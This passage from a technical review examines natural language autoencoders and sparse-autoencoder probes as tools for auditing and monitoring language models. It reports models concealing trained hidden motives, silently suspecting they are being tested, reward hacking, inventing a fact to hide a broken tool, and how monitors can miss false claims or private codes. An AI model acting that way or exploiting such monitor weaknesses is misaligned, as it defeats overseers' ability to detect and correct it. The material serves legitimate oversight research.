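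Unmodified copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the features that a language model would most need at the point where each snippet stops. These summaries are guesses, based only on the text, about what another model is representing. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4.

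Reinforcement learning then improves both models. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions z, and each earns a reward based on the reconstruction AR(z):

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training makes candidate descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. The verbalizer has to learn by trial and error because gradients cannot pass back through discrete words. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

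Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A penalty on the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer, AV₀, also helps to keep the text readable. In its simplest form, the verbalizer AV then maximises

E[r] − β KL(AV‖AV₀)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. For a fixed reconstructor, the best solution to an objective of this form is

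AV(z | h) ∝ AV₀(z | h) exp(r / β)

Each description's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. So if two descriptions were equally likely after the warm start and reconstruct the activations equally well, they stay equally likely, even if one is true and the other is false.

### How the text selects

The Claude NLAs write fewer than 500 tokens per activation, so the verbalizer has to leave things out, and training favours whatever most improves reconstruction. An ideal reconstructor would return the average of all activations that share a description, so a sentence helps to the extent that it narrows down the activation. In the three-coordinate example from the first section, stating whether the model is deceiving would add 0.01 to the FVE. Stating whether the first coordinate is above or below average would add 0.38, if that coordinate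 follows a bell curve. If the description had room for only one of these statements, training would favour the one about the first coordinate, which is also the coordinate PCA would choose.

The score doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the verbalizer wrote "the model is deceiving" exactly when the model was not deceiving, the reconstructor would learn to read the phrase as its opposite, and the FVE would be the same. Only the warm start and the penalty favour the ordinary meaning.

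Text still has advantages over a dictionary of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that English is not limited to a fixed list of concepts, people can read it without studying examples first, and a verbalizer may pick up information that a model does not store along a direction. They also used five tasks with known answers to test whether descriptions become more informative as the FVE rises. Scores improved on all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly; on one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor basis for comparing NLAs of different models.

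### Audits of Claude models

The most convincing result concerns faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They later found such examples, so they could confirm the cause without the NLA.

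In other cases, the researchers checked the descriptions with different interpretability methods. In one, they gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculation tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, supported this.

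They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse references and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector, which made the model switch to a mouse rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, they prompted the model for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common. The second test is stronger because the edited word was unrelated to the words of the answer.

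Auditors particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this suspicion in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never said so. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent in real claude.ai conversations.

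These percentages depend on how many tokens the auditors read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript as aware if even one description showed awareness of a test. If the tokens were independent, a rate of 26 percent would need positive descriptions at only 0.6 percent of tokens, and reading 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to 70 percent. They call this rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The measure also missed suspicions that the model stated openly. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, and even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement showed no sign of suspicion.

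Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. They are right that these experiments can't establish a belief, but an auditor could still use the measure to find which tests the model represents as artificial.

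For the hidden-motive test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, then had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. When the agent could search the pretraining data, it often found the invented documents that way, and the NLA added nothing.

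This NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned the content of the invented documents. The verbalizer could have been recalling that content instead of reading it from the activation. Recall is probably not the whole explanation, because NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A correct lead would help an auditor in either case, but recall would be weaker evidence that the activations contain the motive.

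### Identifying an activation without describing it

The main objection to NLAs is that a description may identify an activation without being true of it. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description whose first part is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, the second could be missing or false without affecting the score. Even if the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

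This argument proves that a description can score well without being true, but true statements might still usually improve the reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims about the input text. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld interpret the second trend as a sign that the score depends on how close a claim is to the text's subject, with true claims doing best because they are usually the closest. They also note that the deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

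Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection more directly. The work is a preliminary draft from October and covers one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to score each candidate description c by the cosine of the angle between its reconstruction and the real activation:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

For each of 40 conversations, the verbalizer's description scored higher on reconstruction than all eight descriptions of other conversations it was compared with. A language model then rewrote the descriptions to change one claim, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, which is compatible with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This result covers the 35 conversations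 with at least one altered version whose change of meaning a judge model had confirmed.

The geometry explains why a small false claim is so hard to detect. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. The new error θ satisfies

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which makes θ about 22.06 degrees. The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for the rivals. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and a description of a different conversation increased it by nearly 24. On this NLA, then, the reconstruction score is almost useless for checking individual claims.

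The experiment is less informative about whether a person could use the descriptions. The supposedly true candidate was always the verbalizer's own description, so anyone who had that description could recognize its wording. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original claims were true, although NLAs often invent details. If half of the edited claims were false before editing and the results for those were at chance, an overall rate of 60 percent would mean a rate of 70 percent for the true claims.

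Denamganaï treats the result as an upper bound on what a human monitor could learn from the descriptions, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation. That seems too strong, because the cosine may discard useful information. In a related test with reworded descriptions, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output separated originals from altered versions with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine. Nobody has tried that classifier on the false rivals. All the claims tested were also about the conversation, which an overseer could check by reading it, and claims about what the model intends remain untested.

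*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness in an NLA for the same model. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions with a false alternative, and the reconstruction score fell by more than 0.05 for 2.1 percent of them. This figure is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be about 7.5 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the score, but hiding the content words ruined it, so the general subject matter accounts for most of the reconstruction.

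Much of the missing detail is probably not in the activation. Probes in Dingeto's study recovered the gist of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. But the warm-start summaries contain examples and quotations, and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. If the activation encodes only that a text is about Korean history, the verbalizer may fill in a plausible king. This fits the errors Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, in which broad themes are right more often than details and the wrong details usually suit the subject.

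The strongest evidence that scoring descriptions by reconstruction doesn't favor true ones may come from an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites. They warm-started one NLA on ordinary descriptions and another on implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, their FVEs were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning, and only 0.7 percent of the second's. The judge was evidently strict, and its accuracy is uncertain. Still, two NLAs with such different content could hardly have scored so similarly if reconstruction depended much on the descriptions being true.

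Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge that their objective doesn't require a description to have any semantic relation to the activation. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and treating descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack other ways to check where they most need them, because nobody can independently observe a production model's hidden motive or its belief that it is being tested.

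That reply goes slightly too far. In the Russian case, a hypothesis about a model's internal state led to evidence elsewhere, and a hidden motive might also leave traces in training data or behaviour. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a useful check based on the rhyming experiment. An auditor edits one claim in a description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the output hardly changes, the score does not support the claim. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two outputs and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

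### Private codes

If the verbalizer and reconstructor train together long enough, they might give words meanings that no outside reader knows. Dingeto shows that this can happen in a small artificial setting. The texts came from templates with slots for particular facts, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the pair came to rely on some false wording to reconstruct activations.

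Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. In the slots with private codes, the share of statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True statements still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Developers of large NLAs could run the same test, but they would have to train a second reconstructor.

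Researchers have found little sign of such codes in the NLAs they have examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their passages. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. They think that enough optimisation would produce a private code, but they have not seen one in their warm-started runs.

Denamganaï obtained a similar result when another model rewrote the descriptions. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1 percent of the distance to a description of a different conversation. However, 5 percent of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would. The rewriting model came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may share tendencies. Shuffling all the words moved the reconstruction by 15 percent,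 which Denamganaï takes as a sign of a convention about word order. But shuffling destroys the ordinary meaning of a sentence, so it would affect any reader.

### Copying the input

A verbalizer can also score highly through text inversion, which means recovering the model's input text from the activations and repeating it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation but argue that full inversion is impossible, because the activations come from contexts longer than the 500 tokens available for a description.

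The length limit offers less protection than that suggests, because even a short quotation can score well on reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. It reached about 0.8 but repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Its scores on their auditing tests were not noticeably worse, so they do not currently consider the copying a major problem.

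But copying cannot explain everything in the descriptions. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For each of four base models, they made three versions with different secrets and gave them all the same prompts, none of which contained any of the secret words. Where the text was identical across versions, the descriptions named the right secret at 12 to 25 percent of tokens and another version's secret at no more than 2.8 percent.

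The verbalizers had been trained only on the base models, so they could not have known the secrets from their own weights either. This result is therefore cleaner evidence than the hidden-motive test was that a verbalizer can read from an activation something the text does not contain. It also suggests that an auditor does not need to train a new NLA for every fine-tuned copy of a model, at least when the change is as limited as this one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between versions of Claude, though they did not study it carefully.

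Bazzani and Mossing tested for information that a model represents but does not report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An overseer with a stronger model should therefore compare the NLA descriptions with what that model infers from the transcript before concluding that the activations provide information the stronger model couldn't get from the transcript.

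### Which tokens to read

Describing every token takes a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per description, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length, and they rule out running NLAs on every token while a production model trains. An overseer therefore still has a read budget, but it now limits how many token positions they can read instead of how many features.

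Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to choose those positions that takes little compute. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token of transcripts from four open models, and had a judge model decide which ones were about the threat being audited. The threats were prompt injections, lies and secret words. In one injection dataset, descriptions of tokens inside the planted text were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as those of tokens outside it.

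A simple ranking based on a token's position and its role in the chat beat the best single signal from the model's computation in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. The 13 signals tested included how unexpected a token was and how much the activation changed. On three of the four datasets, describing 5 percent of positions gave 95.8 percent of the success rate from describing them all, where success means getting at least one description about the threat.

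The ranking was trained on labelled transcripts, and within each dataset the threat always appears in the same part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no such labels, and a real threat could appear anywhere. A loose definition of success also makes the results on the fourth dataset misleading. Its prompts tell the model to protect an access code, so 68 to 86 percent of all positions produced a description that counted as relevant, and choosing positions at random worked almost as well as any other method.

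Another way to save computation is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this makes some signals easier to recover and others harder. When Qwen3-8B had invented a fact to hide that a tool was broken, descriptions revealed the invention more often as the average covered more tokens, until it included tokens beyond the invented passage. Averaging over more tokens made secret words harder to recover, because they were readable mainly at the start of the model's reply.

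### Usefulness during training

Bazzani and Mossing, whose November paper shares an author with the original NLA work, also measured how usefulness changes as reconstruction improves. They trained 12 NLAs of four designs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Besides the tests of age, period and native language, they checked whether the descriptions revealed secret words, concepts added to the activations by steering, and methods for solving mathematics problems. A judge also used the descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer.

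Every score improved substantially in the first 100 steps. Secret words and added concepts kept getting easier to detect for most of the remaining training. The scores for misleading hints and authors' ages stayed roughly flat, perhaps because the activations contain little more information about them. The scores for mathematical methods and a book's period declined, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

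The decline is expected if the descriptions favor information that helps reconstruction. Describing a solution method may add little to the FVE, so with more training the verbalizer can replace it with something more useful to the reconstructor. These results come from a small model and a much shorter training run than a frontier NLA might receive, so usefulness may peak at a different point elsewhere. But a developer who trains until the FVE levels off could end up with a worse tool for some audits.

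Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. A judge model compared each description with the text and with several continuations the model might write. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which avoided errors without adding information. When they applied it only for 50 extra steps at the end, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to added concepts.

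This reward does not cover claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones auditors most need to trust. The judge's instructions give no credit or penalty for these claims because the judge has no way to check them. The NLA may therefore become more reliable about the text, which an auditor can read anyway, without becoming more reliable about what the model believes or intends. A better record on checkable claims could also make an auditor too confident in the claims that can't be checked.

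## Whether better reconstruction gives better detectors

An SAE computes its latents and its reconstruction from the activation, so neither can contain information that the activation lacks. With unlimited labelled examples, the best detector on the activation would do at least as well as the best detector on the latents. Latents can still help by making a good detector easier to learn. A dense probe, which gives a weight to every number in the activation, can fit chance patterns in a small training set, while a probe on 20 meaningful latents is less likely to. Most tests of the second premise, that a reconstruction keeps what oversight needs, therefore use tasks where learning is hard because labels are scarce or wrong, or because the inputs change.

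### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, including in prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get past a model's refusals. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

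The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of requests for testing refusals, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts, including role-play scripts and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. They also made harmless prompts from harmful text by changing the task, for instance to counting the words in the text. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections, one of which contains innocent requests that models often refuse because they look toxic. Two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks appeared only in these prompts. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution.

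A dense linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones.

Probes on SAE latents did worse than the dense probe. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the probe fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the dense probe made almost no errors. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe that can use only a few concepts should be less likely to pick up irrelevant ones. The results were similar whether they chose the latents by mean difference or by a regression with an L1 penalty.

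The original SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because their training data contained none of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and separately continued training the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally. The best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall, training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data made no measurable difference.

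### Lost information or scattered information

A probe on 20 latents can fail because the SAE has lost the signal or because the signal is spread over hundreds of latents. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues trained another dense probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. For any weights w,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

so the only thing this probe lacks is the remainder. It has as many weights as the probe on x, the same labels and the same training prompts, and nothing restricts it to a few latents. Any drop in performance must therefore come from replacing x with x̂. The result also sets a minimum for what the full set of latents could do. Since x̂ is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, a probe with access to all of them could imitate any probe on x̂.

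The table gives the drop compared with the probe on x.

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these drops are in AUROC, like the study's other scores, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction has an AUROC of about 0.95 on out-of-distribution prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it ranks the harmless one higher about 1 time in 20, compared with at most about 1 in 1,000 for the probe on the activation. On in-distribution prompts, the reconstruction kept nearly all the information the probe needed.

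This is direct evidence from a real model against the second premise, but it doesn't quite prove that the reconstruction lost the signal. When many directions separate the training prompts perfectly, replacing x with x̂ can also change which one the probe learns. That direction might fail on new jailbreaks even though another direction in x̂ would still work. A probe trained on labelled reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether the signal survived, but Smith and colleagues report no such probe. An overseer has the same practical problem either way, because new jailbreaks arrive without labels.

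Smith and colleagues suspect that the sparse probes transferred poorly for a mixture of reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent irrelevant patterns as clearly as relevant ones, so a probe limited to a few latents could still rely on the irrelevant ones. The study, along with similar results elsewhere, led the team to put less effort into fundamental SAE research.

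In a discussion of the study, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probes might not transfer better even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thinks a fairer test would let people exclude latents they can see are irrelevant. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result from SAEs, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

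Marks's point weakens the study as a test of whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. It matters less for monitoring, where the overseer mainly needs the chosen latents to catch harmful requests. It also doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which has no sparsity restriction.

### Hard conditions on 113 datasets

One task could be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B and trained each probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation at the last token differed most between the two answers.

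Kantamneni and colleagues simulate a developer choosing a method. The developer has five ordinary methods for raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, and picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data. The researchers then measure that method's AUROC on separate test data. They repeat the process with SAE probes added to the options, and count any increase in test AUROC as the benefit of having SAEs. Choosing on validation data matters because an earlier version of their analysis picked the best method by its test score, which made SAEs look useful on some noisy datasets.

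With plenty of balanced data, the developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce (as few as two in total), or when one class made up as little as 5 percent of the examples. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested their effect by comparing an SAE probe directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half of the labels. The SAE probe again had no advantage. On eight tasks with changed inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, it often did worse.

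In one of the failures, a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. The description did not mention this limit. An overseer who picked a latent for bomb-making instructions by its description could miss the same request in another language.

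Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to the test Marks prefers. They had a language model rank a probe's eight latents by relevance to the task, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. The gains were small compared with the loss from changing the inputs, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main problem.

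### Reconstruction scores and probe scores

Better reconstruction seems to improve SAE probes in some cases but not others, depending on how the SAE achieves it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0, which generally improves reconstruction, also improved probes. Wider dictionaries, which usually improve reconstruction too, made almost no difference to probes and may have hurt them slightly. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

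This is likely because raising L0 leaves more latents active at each token, so a weak signal is more likely to be represented. A better design at the same L0 may instead raise the FVE by reconstructing the large parts of the activation more accurately, without representing any more of the weak signals.

Besides sparse probing, SAEBench tests whether SAEs can help remove knowledge from a model or a bias from a classifier. In a post about their own results, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels note that newer SAE designs do not consistently do better on most of SAEBench's tasks either. They conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about, and they want developers to train SAEs more directly for those tasks, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse.

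### Combining information from many tokens

SAE probes have done better when they can use every token of a text. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The researchers used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text.

Max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (5, −5) and (−5, 5), and the feature of interest lies along (1, 1)/√2. Neither token contains the feature, since both projections are zero. But max-pooling each coordinate across the tokens gives (5, 5), which has a large projection onto the feature's direction. Projecting each token first and then max-pooling gives the right answer, zero. An SAE supplies thousands of projections that may be worth pooling this way.

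When Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled the latents on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent for SAE probes at the last token. They then gave the raw activations a comparable opportunity, with an attention probe:

score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ)

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ))

Training an attention probe sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, the direction the probe reads. When attention probes were added to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

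Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, found more favourable results in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They monitored GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, and their probe used the 1,000 with the largest mean differences after max-pooling. It generally beat a probe on the raw activation at the last token. For harassment, even 10 latents were competitive when there were plenty of labels.

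An SAE probe of this kind adds little computation to a live monitor. Tillman and Mossing replaced the SAE's TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training, so a monitor can compute just the 1,000 latents it needs. They also tested prompted probing, which adds a question about the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a probe on the activation that follows. Prompted probing needed fewer labels and transferred better, but it requires another pass through the model. They recommend it for overseers with enough compute for the extra pass, and SAE probes otherwise. They also warn that a monitoring question could lead a deceptive model to hide its deception. A probe on the original activations avoids this risk.

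Tillman and Mossing's SAE leaves only about 64 latents active at each token, which may discard useful signals, so they also trained probes on pre-activations, the latents' values before the activation function sets most of them to zero. This helped on film reviews, where a probe on last-token pre-activations was competitive with the raw probe. In those reviews, the last token seems to hold most of the signal, and max-pooling mainly adds noise. With max-pooling, pre-activations and ordinary latents did about equally well, perhaps because max-pooling keeps a latent's signal if the latent is active at even one token.

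The recovery partly follows from algebra, because the pre-activations, W_enc(x − b), are a linear function of the activation x. If the rows of W_enc span the activation space, a linear probe on all the pre-activations can produce the same scores as a linear probe on x. Success with 1,000 pre-activations shows that the encoder's directions are useful to read, but not that the sparse reconstruction keeps the signal.

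Tillman and Mossing didn't test attention probes, so the advantage they found for SAEs might shrink in that comparison, as it did for Kantamneni and colleagues. They also tested how well probes for harassment and violence transferred to new languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than last-token probes that were equally good on familiar data.

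Pooling also makes the positive results of Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, harder to interpret. They add up each latent's values over a text, record only whether the total exceeds 1, and train logistic regression on these ones and zeros, whereas their probe on the raw activation uses only the last token. On jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, the pooled latents usually beat both that probe and a classifier based on word counts. In one comparison on toxic text in several languages, they had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes on small selections of latents.

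The full set of latents therefore retains much of the information needed for safety classification. But the SAE probe combined all tokens while the raw activation probe used only one, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring latents to activations. It is also weak evidence about monitors that read only a few latents, because the classifier uses at least 16,000. Using the full set also did not solve the problem of changed inputs. Classifiers trained on English text had F1 scores 15 to 20 percent lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. In a comparison that included such transfers, small selections of latents had a higher average F1 and varied less than the full set, although the full set's best results were higher.

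### Personal data at Rakuten

Pooling can't explain the results in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), because the probes classify each token separately. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. The training data was synthetic for privacy reasons, but the test data included real messages in English and Japanese. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model, and the latents of an SAE that has 32,768 of them.

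On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes whose settings Goodfire had tuned extensively. Its performance also dropped less from synthetic to real data. It matched a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task when only exact matches counted, but did worse when partial matches also counted.

Goodfire also reports that the SAE probe achieved an F1 of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent for asking the same Llama model directly. It reports that the probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models with comparable accuracy. Probes on raw activations offer the same cost savings.

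Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the shift was larger, the dictionary was narrower and the labels were attached to tokens, or because much of the text was Japanese. Some evidence supports the language explanation. On data like the training data, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in Japanese and mixed-language text but not in English, although the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE design.

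The choice of classifier may also have contributed. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations, the best options it found for each. Both methods build decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This works better when individual numbers are meaningful, as latents often are and raw coordinates usually aren't. That would be a benefit of SAEs, but it would come more from their readable units, the subject of the third premise, than from accurate reconstruction. Goodfire built the probes it evaluated, and the real messages are private, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

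### Monitors for reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Two monitors from 2026 target behaviour closer to what worries overseers most. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao built the first, described in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained SAEs on activations from both copies, compressed the latents with PCA and trained a linear classifier to tell which copy an activation came from. The monitor averages the classifier's output over tokens and four layers, so it can produce estimates while the model is still writing.

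Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on copies of the model that they had not used to train it. Reward-hacking examples made up 5 to 90 percent of these copies' fine-tuning data. The monitor's F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

That is encouraging, but Wilhelm and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on raw activations, so we can't tell whether the SAEs helped. The labels also record which copy produced an activation, not whether that answer contained a hack, so the classifier could rely on any difference in style between the two fine-tuning sets. At most layers, the classifier separated the copies better with 64 or 256 principal components of the latents than with two, so choosing only the two components with the most variance left out useful information.

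*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The paper's monitor checks for this during fine-tuning by tracking the model's activations along seven directions, which represent traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction is the model's mean activation under system prompts that embody the trait minus its mean under prompts that contradict it. The monitor measures how far the average activation has moved along each direction since fine-tuning began, and a regression predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

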